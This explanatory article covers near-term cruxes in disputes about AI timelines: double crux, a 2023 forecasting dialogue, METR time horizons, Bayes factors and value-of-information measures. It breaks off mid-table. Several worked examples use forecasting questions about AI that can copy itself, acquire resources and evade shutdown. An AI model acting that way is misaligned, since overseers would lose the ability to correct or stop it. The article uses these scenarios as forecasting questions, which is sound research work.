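# Near-term cruxes in disagreements about AI timelines

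## What a near-term crux is, and the disagreement it was used on

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. It is made up of credences, which are the probabilities a person gives to claims, such as 30% that AI could do most office work by 2035. Forecasters often summarise a timeline by its median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Well-informed people's medians for AI that transforms the economy differ by decades.

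Disagreements about AI timelines tend to last because nobody can check a forecast for 2040 or 2065 now, and events in the meantime may not prove either side wrong. Funders, governments and researchers still have to base their plans on somebody's forecast. One way to make progress is to look for near-term cruxes, which are claims that observation can settle within a few years and whose resolution would change a person's view on the distant question. The idea combines forecasting with double crux, an older technique for handling disagreement.

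### Double crux

Duncan Sabien published the first full public explanation of double crux in 2016, for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their view on the main question. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both.

The technique starts from a disputed claim, A. The two people look for a second disputed claim, B, such that the person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false, and the person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true. They then test B. If B is as hard to test as A, they look for a claim C that relates to B in the same way, and so on until they reach something they can research or try out.

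Sabien's example is a disagreement about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. The supporter thinks uniforms soften class distinctions, since rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. The opponent thinks uniforms have no such effect. If each would switch sides on learning they were wrong about this effect, they have found a double crux, and they can look at schools instead of trading opinions about uniforms. Sabien counts finding the double crux as progress, even before anyone has looked. In *Double Crux*, a later version for CFAR's handbook, Sabien defines success as agreement on the same if-then statements: if uniforms prevent bullying, schools should have them, and if they do not, schools should not.

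The two people first need to operationalize their question, which means restating it specifically enough that observers can agree on the outcome. For example, a count of bullying reports is a better test of school uniforms than whether they "make students feel better about themselves." Vague words can also hide a disagreement. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he found that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

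Few real beliefs depend on a single claim. Sabien acknowledges this and mentions the case of two people who each have about eight supporting claims, any five of which would be enough to support the belief. He advises them to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best.

### A slow reception

In *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* (2017), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Raemon complained that double crux had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR and that people seemed to learn it mostly by word of mouth. Local groups that met to practise it had trouble finding disagreements to work on. Their members already shared most beliefs, found within minutes that they held their opinions only weakly, or differed over moral intuitions that no fact could change. Strangers online disagreed often but didn't trust each other enough to use the technique. Raemon was most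 bothered by long-running disputes between people who ought to have been able to settle them, such as the one that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had left unresolved.

Readers who replied had similar experiences. One had twice tried the method on a practical question and both times ended up debating how to add up different people's welfare, although both parties were utilitarians. Several asked for public examples, and the only one offered was Sarah Constantin's *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (2017), a write-up of a live session. She and her partner had traced their dispute to whether their community's projects for improving human reasoning were making progress. He thought they were, and she had not yet seen evidence that convinced her. Her post gave the lessons of the session but not the conversation itself. An audience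 member added that the two could have changed each other's minds without discussing the points that mattered to those watching.

None of this tests the technique. Sabien wrote in the handbook that it had "yet to receive formal study", and the complaints come from a few self-selected users. But they do point to a practical weakness, which is that the search for B can end in a philosophical question that no observation would help resolve.

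### What the near-term version adds

A near-term crux needs an observation, a date and a size of update. In the uniforms dispute, suppose the supporter is 80% confident that uniforms are worth having, the opponent is 30% confident, and a school district is about to begin a two-year trial. Before it starts, both write down what they will think afterwards. If bullying reports fall by a fifth or more, the opponent will go up to 60%. If they do not, the supporter will come down to 50%. The observation is the number of reports, the date is the end of the trial, and each update is 30 points. Neither person has to abandon a position outright.

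That last feature suits AI timelines. People disagree about a whole probability distribution, so a single fact will rarely turn a "yes" into a "no", and a crux becomes a matter of degree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), made the idea precise for a study of forecasters who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. They defined the strongest near-term cruxes as forecasting questions resolving by 2030 that would produce the largest expected change in the participants' beliefs. "Expected" means that each possible change is weighted by the probability of the answer that would cause it. A startling event that almost nobody thinks will happen may therefore be a poor crux.

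### The dialogue of November 2023

The main worked example for AI timelines is a three-hour written conversation. Oliver Habryka moderated it and published the full exchange on LessWrong as *AI Timelines* (2023). He had invited three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject and still disagreed. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Ege Erdil at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. The first part of the conversation dealt mainly with the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Cotra, and the second with the disagreement between the two of them and Erdil.

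Habryka fixed two questions in advance:

- When could AI take over 99% of the jobs that people in 2023 did entirely remotely?
- When will humanity, or whatever succeeds it, use 1,000 times as much energy as it did in 2023?

The wording of the jobs question came from one of Cotra's slide decks. The question is about what AI could do, so a delay while employers decide whether to use the systems does not count. The energy question is about physical consequences, since a thousandfold rise would require a far larger economy. Habryka called both questions far from perfect as measures of AI risk, but expected them to reveal most of the differences between the three.

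Their medians on the jobs question were as follows. The calendar years are the ones that came up in the conversation.

| Forecaster | Employer at the time | Median | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 4 years | 2027 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy | 13 years | 2037 |
| Ege Erdil | Epoch | 40 years | 2065 |

The group soon put the energy question aside. Erdil had opened by saying he was generally sceptical of arguments with wild conclusions, such as a thousandfold increase in energy use within ten or twenty years. The reply was that models and debate are a better guide than how wild a conclusion sounds. Nobody saw a way to settle that, so they turned to jobs, where Erdil's scepticism played a smaller part.

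### Three starting positions

Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model, which predicts when transformative AI will arrive by estimating how much computing power, or compute, it would take to train such a system and when developers will have that much. In the model, better algorithms reduce the compute required. Cotra had written a draft report using this approach, and Tom Davidson had extended it to include the help that AI systems would give to AI research before they could do all of it.

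Kokotajlo thought that the existing approach would be enough. His estimate of the compute required was centred a few factors of ten below Cotra's. He gave less weight than she did to comparisons with the human brain, and he doubted that tasks with slow feedback, such as running a company, need vastly more training than tasks with fast feedback, such as balancing a broom. He thought a developer could train a model on perhaps 100 trillion short examples and then add 100 million or fewer long ones, each lasting a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. He expected the result to be agents, programs in which a language model takes one action after another towards a goal. He guessed that agents able to do an engineer's work at ten times human speed would make research at OpenAI go something like ten times faster. He conceded that AI companies had moved with less conviction than he used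 to expect, but thought that this meant a delay of a few years at most.

Cotra by then agreed that language models plus tinkering were the most likely route. She expected it to take larger models and more "schlep", the group's word for tedious practical work. Language models were still poor at learning new things from the material in front of them, and they behaved erratically on strange or hostile inputs. She didn't think either weakness was fatal, but she saw both as reasons to expect delay. Another reason was that the products of 2023 were about as good as those she had pictured for 2021. She put roughly 25% on AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs within three or four years, while Kokotajlo's median implied about 50%. She also gave 15% to a world at least as slow as the one Erdil described. Kokotajlo felt that they agreed qualitatively but disagreed quantitatively.

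Erdil differed from the others in how much he trusted models like Davidson's. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would look back on such a model and find that it had captured all or most of what mattered, which he considered a high probability for one class of models in such an uncertain field. He would more or less agree with Cotra if the models were right, but if they were wrong, he saw no other clear path to such AI, and his timeline became much longer.

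Suppose, for illustration, that AI has an 80% chance of reaching the threshold within forty years if the models are right. With even odds that they are right, this contributes 40 percentage points to the overall probability. A median of forty years requires 50 points, so the other 10 must come from the worlds in which the models fail, which means a 20% chance within forty years in those worlds. Erdil described his median as the betting odds he would accept on intuition. His distribution also had a very long tail, with a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175.

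So the same news could matter very differently to the three of them. A somewhat better coding model bears directly on how much scale and schlep remain, which Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed about. Erdil already expected AI to become valuable without transforming the economy, so an observation could shift his view only if it bore on whether the whole framework was missing something.

### Time horizon, a later yardstick

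In 2023 the three had no common measure of how large a task an AI system could complete. They relied on anecdotes, such as reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could not play tic-tac-toe properly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

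METR describes the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then runs the AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer. In symbols, the chance of success on a task of human length t is

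1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is one half.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also assume someone new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week. An employee who knows the code would often be much quicker.

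Time horizons vary with the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

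The best systems also became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

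## Finding a crux and wording it so that it can be checked

The three forecasters had no written procedure, but their conversation went through five steps that other people can copy:

1. Fix a question that everybody will answer.
2. Draw each person's probability distribution over the answer.
3. Ask each person which of their own beliefs the others most reject.
4. For each belief that comes up, ask: "Would you update if you saw this?"
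5. Turn whatever survives into an event that other people could observe, with a date.

Habryka took care of the first two steps in advance. Partway through, he checked that the three were still answering the same question by asking how much their forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Kokotajlo had assumed a delay of no more than a year. Cotra counted regulation among the things that ordinarily slow any important technology. Erdil worried less about these particular obstacles than about ones he hadn't thought of. These answers didn't seem to explain a gap of decades between forecasts, so the group moved on.

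The third step has people describe one another's views, which shows where they can't. Kokotajlo had a lot to say about Cotra's estimate of the compute required, but admitted that he did not yet understand Erdil's position. The fourth step came late, and for most of the first half the participants argued about whether a belief was true before anyone had established how much it mattered.

### What became of the candidates

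Cotra's main candidate was in-context learning, a model's ability to learn something new from the text in its prompt. Early demonstrations with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had not impressed her. Given a few English sentences with French translations, GPT-3 would translate the next one. But it had already learned both languages in training, so the examples only showed it that the task was translation. GPT-4 seemed able to learn new party games, though they may have been in its training data. Humans are far better at learning new things, and can run companies, for example, with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah.

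Kokotajlo found this plausible in the abstract but less so when he thought about coding. GPT-4 already coded well, and he did not see a ten-year gap between it and an AI engineer working at ten times human speed. Cotra agreed that AI research was the most likely place for dramatic early effects. She also thought developers could make up for weak learning, for example by having a model write down lessons and look them up later. Their only remaining disagreement was about how much extra work would be needed.

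The discussion of robustness, meaning steady behaviour on strange or hostile inputs, followed the same pattern. Kokotajlo argued that AI systems need to notice their mistakes and recover, not avoid every mistake. Cotra agreed, but said they were really discussing whether that would take four years or more than four. She added that doubt on any point then favours "more than four". She didn't apply the same argument to twenty years because there are many more examples of big, difficult changes to society happening over twenty years than over four.

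Kokotajlo didn't think schlep was the main crux, because it only delayed his forecast and did not change his estimate of the compute required. The remaining dispute was about how useful the first AI engineers would be. Kokotajlo expected them to speed up algorithmic progress tenfold, with the supply of chips growing no faster than before. Cotra expected a tenfold gain only after companies had improved the systems and reorganised their work around them.

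Habryka suggested the compute overhang as a crux. This is the room to scale up training quickly by buying more of the chips already available. Once developers have used it up, they have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would arrive before the overhang was used up, while Cotra put the probability at about 25%.

The overhang magnified their disagreement more than it explained it. Suppose extra spending can multiply training compute by 100 over the next four years, and each further factor of ten then takes six years. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI needs 100 times today's compute expects it in four years, while one who thinks it needs 1,000 times expects it in ten. A modest disagreement about compute becomes a large one about dates, but the reasons for it are the ones the group had already been discussing.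 The overhang also takes about as long to resolve as Kokotajlo's forecast itself, which makes it less useful as a near-term crux.

The last candidate crux was Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Cotra thought Kokotajlo's timetable allowed little time for such delays. Kokotajlo added about three years to his forecast to allow for delay, and suspected that the others multiplied theirs instead. The reply was that multiplying is normal and adding needs special justification.

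Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps and guess how long each will take, but not when they extend a trend. Nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for delays, for example. He saw his shortest scenarios as plans and his longer ones as trends, so he doubled the time only for the short ones. He could easily picture success in 2025, about two years away, and doubling that time gave 2027. He was open to adding a few more years, but not fifteen. This was a real difference in method, but nobody named an observation that would settle it.

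### Why they agreed on quality and not on quantity

Kokotajlo and Cotra accepted nearly all the same considerations, but neither could measure how many years it would take to overcome the weaknesses they agreed on. Cotra described the gap between her 25% and his 50% as one bit of evidence, or roughly one doubling, though the odds triple, from 1:3 to 1:1. She said it is easy to find that much evidence somewhere and hard to argue about whether it is really worth one bit.

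More evidence did not quickly resolve these candidate cruxes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, revisited the dialogue in early 2025 and commented under Habryka's post that most of the considerations still seemed unresolved, including in-context learning and robustness. Cotra agreed, even though her own timeline had become much shorter. The claim "robustness is poor" has no date or threshold, so two people can see the same year of progress and both still believe it.

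### The transfer test

The most productive question came out of discussing the future Erdil expected, in which AI becomes valuable without transforming the economy. The others pressed him on what the systems of 2030 would lack. He thought they might lose track of long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complex code, or judge poorly which research to pursue. Kokotajlo asked him to name a coding task that he would be surprised to see AI do by 2025. Erdil did not name one during the dialogue, but he answered a question about transfer, an AI system's ability to quickly learn tasks unlike those it was trained on.

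In the proposed test, developers train a system to learn new video games by giving it a game it has never seen in each round and rewarding it for its score. The training games are platformers, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. The developers then give the system a first-person shooter, a genre it has never played, and it plays decently after about an hour of subjective time spent experimenting. Erdil said that if he saw this in 2025, he would probably update substantially towards the others' views.

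According to the closing summary in Habryka, which all three approved, the test affected each of them differently:

| Forecaster | Role of transfer in the forecast | Effect of seeing strong transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Its absence is one of his top reasons for expecting AI not to speed up the economy and AI research very much | Moves towards Cotra's timeline |
| Cotra | AI can speed up research without it, but the gaps will cause delays | Moves towards Kokotajlo's timeline |
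| Kokotajlo | AI can speed up research without it, and fairly soon | Not a crux |

Cotra and Kokotajlo both expected the first transformative systems to be specialists. Cotra compared them to grizzly bears, which inherit an instinct for catching salmon. An AI trained as an engineer would have coding instincts but, given a body, would not quickly learn to hunt antelope, whereas a prehistoric baby brought to the present could learn to code. Cotra was unsure whether AI would be able to adapt that well to unfamiliar tasks even within a decade, and leaned slightly towards no.

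Habryka writes in his introduction to the dialogue that much better transfer would move all three towards shorter timelines, which seems to contradict the closing summary. The two are compatible if only a positive result would change Kokotajlo's forecast. Strong transfer would support his forecast, but the forecast doesn't depend on it, so he would have no reason to lengthen his timelines if it failed to appear. A test can therefore be a crux for some people in a disagreement and not for others. This one could have brought Erdil and Cotra closer to Kokotajlo, but a failure would have left all three about where they were.

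The wording also needs work, because "decently" doesn't specify a score and the result depends on what the system saw in training. The training problem came up again later in the same conversation, when Kokotajlo described a future model that could play board games and some video games well on the first try. One response was that somebody with Erdil's views should care a lot about whether the model had practised on similar games. If it had, playing well would be little evidence of transfer.

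### A criterion that binds both sides

Kokotajlo and Erdil found a better crux over dinner, and Kokotajlo posted it on 29 November 2023 in the comments under Habryka's post. Kokotajlo had many ideas for machine-learning experiments, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, but he was a philosopher and did not code. The crux was when AI assistants would replace machine-learning engineers well enough for him to carry out most of these experiments. He would design them and interpret the results, and the AI would write and debug the code. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, while Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15.

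Erdil would update towards Kokotajlo if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo would update towards Erdil if it did not. Erdil confirmed that this was accurate.

Under this criterion, unlike the transfer test, a failure would be as informative as a success. The deadline is late 2027, long before Erdil's median. The criterion also avoids the argument about how AI systems learn, because the assistant can be either a specialist or a general learner as long as it can do the engineering, which both men considered important to the speed of AI research.

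One weakness of this crux is that Kokotajlo decides whether the assistants are good enough, and he has a stake in the answer. What counts as "most" of his ideas can also change, because he may drop the hard ones or think of new ones that suit the tools he has. The two said which way they would update but not by how much. If the assistants succeed in year six, Kokotajlo will already have moved towards Erdil, even though Erdil's forecast will have been badly wrong. A neutral judge and a fixed list of experiments would solve the first two problems.

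### When the real crux has no good measure

Steve Newman, a software engineer, challenged Kokotajlo's four-year median in the comments. His benchmark was a software project that would take a reasonably skilled person a week. He argued that such a project would require long-term memory and the ability to try something and revise the plan, and that language models lacked both. Developers had workarounds, such as giving a model a searchable store of notes, but Newman expected these to be too rigid for messy real work. He also pointed out that language models had improved by training on enormous amounts of text, and that no similar supply existed of week-long chains of thought or difficult debugging sessions.

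Kokotajlo agreed that there would be no human-level AI without progress on memory and exploration. If he saw no such progress in four years, he said, he would admit he had been totally wrong about something. But he thought the workarounds might be good enough after a few years of tinkering, and he asked Newman for predictions they could bet on.

Newman suggested two versions. The first was whether an AI coding assistant could complete 80% of the real tasks that would take a skilled engineer, already familiar with the project, some amount of time X. The second was whether it could work usefully for time X before anyone needed to check on it. He preferred the first because it was less ambiguous. If the threshold were much lower than 80%, an unreliable system could pass by luck, and if it were much higher, passing might require superhuman performance.

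He could not think of a test that measured memory and exploration directly. The two men had agreed on what mattered but could only measure a proxy for it, the length of task an AI can handle. METR's time horizon later took almost the same form, though it uses a 50% success rate and measures a task's length by how long it takes a human who is new to the project. A proxy like this is useful only if both people agree beforehand that it tracks what they disagree about.

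### Two cases from 2025

People could find cruxes faster once time horizons were available. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. Kokotajlo asked a sceptic in the comments to sketch the next year or three in as much detail as possible. He said that otherwise each of them would be tempted to remember only the predictions that favoured their own side. People who had repeated the 2023 exercise had also told him that writing out their own median scenario was more valuable than the discussion, as he reported under Habryka's post.

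The sceptic expected no superhuman AI engineers before 2030, while Kokotajlo gave them a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2028. That disagreement would take a long time to settle, so Kokotajlo asked whether METR's time horizons would level off over the next year instead of growing at least fourfold. The sceptic expected them to level off, and was more confident that they would not grow sixteenfold in two years. Kokotajlo said his timeline would lengthen significantly if horizons fell behind the trend. The sceptic would become very worried that human-level AI was near if the trend continued.

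They had found a double crux in a few messages, but their wording left a gap. Fourfold growth in a year means doubling every six months. Kokotajlo had elsewhere put the long-run trend at a doubling roughly every 200 days, or about 3.5-fold growth a year. Growth exactly on that trend would have fallen short of his threshold without being close to a plateau.

A third commenter rejected the crux altogether. He could easily imagine AI passing METR's eight-hour tests within 21 months, but did not expect such a model to do a day's work as a software engineer. He thought the crux was whether performance on the tests would carry over to real jobs.

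In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The company had given few intermediate predictions. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published late that year, Greenblatt restated the forecast to say that AI would be able to automate AI research almost completely, do nearly all the remote scientific work at most individual companies or labs in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would count the forecast as false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. His own probability for powerful AI by early 2027 was about 6%. He took Anthropic's to be around 50%, although the company's wording varied.

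A test in mid-2027 comes too late to help anyone plan for early 2027. Greenblatt wanted earlier events that Anthropic expected, that he did not expect, and that would substantially change his view if they happened. One existing candidate was the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt considered this a poor measure, because the share of code that AI writes is a weak indicator of how much more work gets done. Anthropic's staff reported that its model Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, even though it probably wrote most of the code they kept.

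So he built a timeline himself. He took the one in *AI 2027*, compressed it to 60% of its length, and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027:

| Date | Speed of research engineers, compared with no AI | What AI can do inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
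| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not needed | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not needed | All or nearly all AI research |

Outsiders cannot see most of this, so Redwood Research also gives a rough conversion. Greenblatt guessed that an AI system's horizon on a company's internal engineering tasks is half its METR time horizon. To succeed at most eight-hour tasks in March 2026, a system would then need a METR horizon of about 16 hours. On the existing trend, he expected systems to reach that horizon only at the end of 2026. Anyone following METR's results could notice early whether progress was about nine months ahead of trend.

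These milestones commit Greenblatt more than Anthropic, because he had to guess what the company expected and assumed fairly smooth progress with no sudden breakthrough. If AI missed the March milestone, Anthropic could fairly reply that it had never made that prediction. Greenblatt wished the company would publish intermediate predictions of its own.

### A checklist for wording a crux

- Ask each person separately whether the event would move them, and in which direction.
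- Write down what each person will conclude if the deadline passes without the event, or if the result falls somewhere in between.
- Replace words such as "most" and "decently" with a number or a fixed list.
- If it matters how an AI system acquired an ability, specify what its training may include.
- If the test is a proxy, agree on what it stands for.
- Choose a judge who can see the evidence and has no stake in the answer.
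- Set the deadline early enough for people to change their plans.

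## Putting numbers on how far each person would move

Towards the end of the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo proposed measuring how much near-term events would change each person's mind. He wrote a short scenario in six stages, from early 2024 to late 2026, and asked each participant how probable they would consider "AGI by 2027" if events reached each stage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, but the group did not settle on a definition. Cotra had just said that she disliked the term, and Erdil expected that AI would meet some definitions before others as it improved.

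### Six stages and three sets of credences

These are the stages and the answers, as Habryka published them:

| Stage | Date | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2023 | | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | A company releases a model better than GPT-4 that can read a screen and operate a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Third quarter of 2024 | The model becomes a general assistant that works in the background and can write and debug code | 65% | 37% | 12% |
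| 3 | Early 2025 | A larger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | Third quarter of 2025 | Millions of people treat a newer model as a colleague, its skills keep growing, and some claim that it doubles the productivity of engineers at AI companies | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | Early 2026 | The next version does basically all the AI research at its parent company, while humans watch and make suggestions | 95% | 87% | 95% |

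Stage 6 is superintelligent AGI in the third quarter of 2026, which would put everybody at 100%.

The scenario was a thought experiment. In early 2025, replying to Habryka, Greenblatt asked whether Kokotajlo had meant it as his main prediction or as an optimistic case for AI progress. Kokotajlo replied that it was not his median forecast and that he only wanted to find out what evidence would move people. His median was about a year later than the scenario.

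The stages were also vague. Erdil based his figures on his "best interpretation" of them, and another participant warned that it would be tricky to decide whether each one had happened. Kokotajlo agreed, but still thought the exercise worthwhile.

### From credences to Bayes factors

Percentage-point changes are a poor guide to how strongly somebody reacts to evidence. Rises from 50% to 65% and from 80% to 95% are both 15 points, but the second requires much stronger evidence. Converting each credence p to odds, p / (1 − p), shows the difference. The first rise takes the odds from 1 to about 1.9, and the second from 4 to 19.

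A Bayes factor is the number by which an observation multiplies a person's odds. It also equals the number of times likelier the person considers the observation if the claim is true than if it is false. For Erdil, the step from stage 4 to stage 5 takes the odds from 0.43 to 19, which is a Bayes factor of about 44. The same calculation for every step gives:

| Step | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
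| Start to stage 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Stage 1 to 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Stage 2 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Stage 3 to 4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| All four steps combined | 9 | 12 | 6.7 |
| Stage 4 to 5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 44 |

Up to stage 4, the three react similarly to the same news. Erdil's combined factor is only a little lower than Kokotajlo's, although their medians on the jobs question were 36 years apart. Most of their remaining disagreement at stage 4 comes from their different starting estimates. Cotra's updates are spread fairly evenly across the stages because she found the whole scenario plausible and had the same doubts about scale and schlep throughout.

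Erdil's jump at stage 5 surprised the others. He said the key phrase for him was "basically doing all the work by itself." He took this to mean that AI was doing nearly everything involved in running an AI company, which he found hard to imagine without AGI. Another participant had pictured something narrower, in which AI systems did the research and humans managed them. Erdil said that on this reading he would be far below 95%, and might move up from stage 4 only slightly or not at all. If he went from 30% to 35%, for example, the Bayes factor would be 1.3 instead of 44.

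So the largest number in the table depends on an ambiguous phrase. It is also sensitive to rounding, because a small change in a credence near 100% changes the odds a lot. The factor would have been 37 if Erdil had answered 94%, and 56 if he had answered 96%.

### Why progress can widen a disagreement

Reaching stage 4 would bring Kokotajlo and Cotra closer, from 30 points apart to 15. But it would push Kokotajlo and Erdil further apart, from 44 points to 60, even though both would become more confident in AGI by 2027. This is mostly because the gap is measured in percentage points, and evidence of a given strength moves somebody at 50% by many more points than somebody at 6%. If Erdil had applied Kokotajlo's factor of 9, he would have reached only about 36%, and the gap would still have grown to 54 points.

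Nobody asked the three what they would think if the stages failed to occur. Their answers can be partly reconstructed from a rule of probability, which is that a person's credence must equal the average of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who expected the evidence to raise their credence on average would have reason to raise it already. For a single event, the rule is:

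current credence = (chance of the event × credence if it happens) + (chance that it does not happen × credence if it does not)

The probability each person assigns to stage 4 being reached on schedule is still missing, but the rule limits how high it can be. Erdil's can be at most 20%, since a 20% chance of ending up at 30% already accounts for all of his current 6%. Kokotajlo's can be at most about 56%.

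For illustration, suppose Kokotajlo gives stage 4 a 30% chance and Erdil gives it 10%. These two figures are invented. The rule then gives:

- Kokotajlo: 50% = 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × x, so x is about 33%.
- Erdil: 6% = 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × x, so x is about 3%.

If stage 4 does not arrive on time, the gap shrinks from 44 points to about 30. Both men think this is the more likely outcome, so the expected gap is smaller than the current one. It is about 39 points if Kokotajlo is right that stage 4 has a 30% chance of arriving on time, and 33 points if Erdil is right that the chance is 10%.

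Neither man expects his own estimate to change on average, but each expects the other's to move towards his. Kokotajlo expects Erdil to rise from 6% to about 11%, and Erdil expects Kokotajlo to fall from 50% to about 39%. They expect this only because they disagree about how likely stage 4 is. If they gave stage 4 the same probability, the expected gap would be at least as wide as it is now. Sabien's double crux likewise requires disagreement about the smaller claim.

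### Value of information and value of discrimination

In a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Rosenberg and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into two general measures. Value of information is how much a person expects to learn about the main question, U, from the answer to a smaller question, C. Value of discrimination is how much the answer to C is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts of U.

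Both measures need a way to express the distance between two probabilities. The study uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no question is:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the expected gain in accuracy from forecasting p instead of q when p is right. Accuracy here means the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The researchers preferred logarithms to percentage points because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

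If P(U|C) is the probability of U given that C happens, then:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

In the study's example, a forecaster called Alice gives a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If AI does show this by 2030, her estimate of the risk of catastrophe will rise to 28%. Otherwise, under the averaging rule, it will fall to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%.

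With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.00797 for the rise and 0.00267 for the fall. Weighting them by 35% and 65% gives a value of information of about 0.0045. The most Alice could get is about 0.217, from being told for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Her question has about 2.1% of that value. Although small, this share would have ranked it among the best questions for the more worried participants in the study.

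Value of discrimination is the disagreement two people have now minus the disagreement they can expect after C resolves. It is positive if C should bring them together and negative if C should drive them apart. The disagreement between credences a and b is D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to (a − b) × log(ratio of their odds). Since the two people usually disagree about the chance of C, the study uses the geometric mean of their odds.

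For Kokotajlo and Erdil, the invented chances of stage 4 arriving, 30% and 10%, combine to about 18%. Their disagreement is 0.53 now, and its expected value once they learned whether stage 4 had arrived would be 0.42. The value of discrimination is therefore about 0.10, or a fifth of the disagreement. Different invented chances would give a different answer, so it makes sense to ask people how likely they think each event is as well as how they would react to it.

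### What happened in a formal test

The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Half were sceptical about AI risk, including nine superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other half were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject and were worried about the risk. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, while worried participants spent a median of 31.

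The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It was not about timelines. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all resolving by 2030. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then used the averaging rule to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

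The table below shows some of the results. The middle columns give the median value of information as a share of the value of a perfect answer, and the last column gives the median effect on disagreement between a sceptic and a worried participant.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Worried participants | Expected effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% | Narrows by 5.35% |
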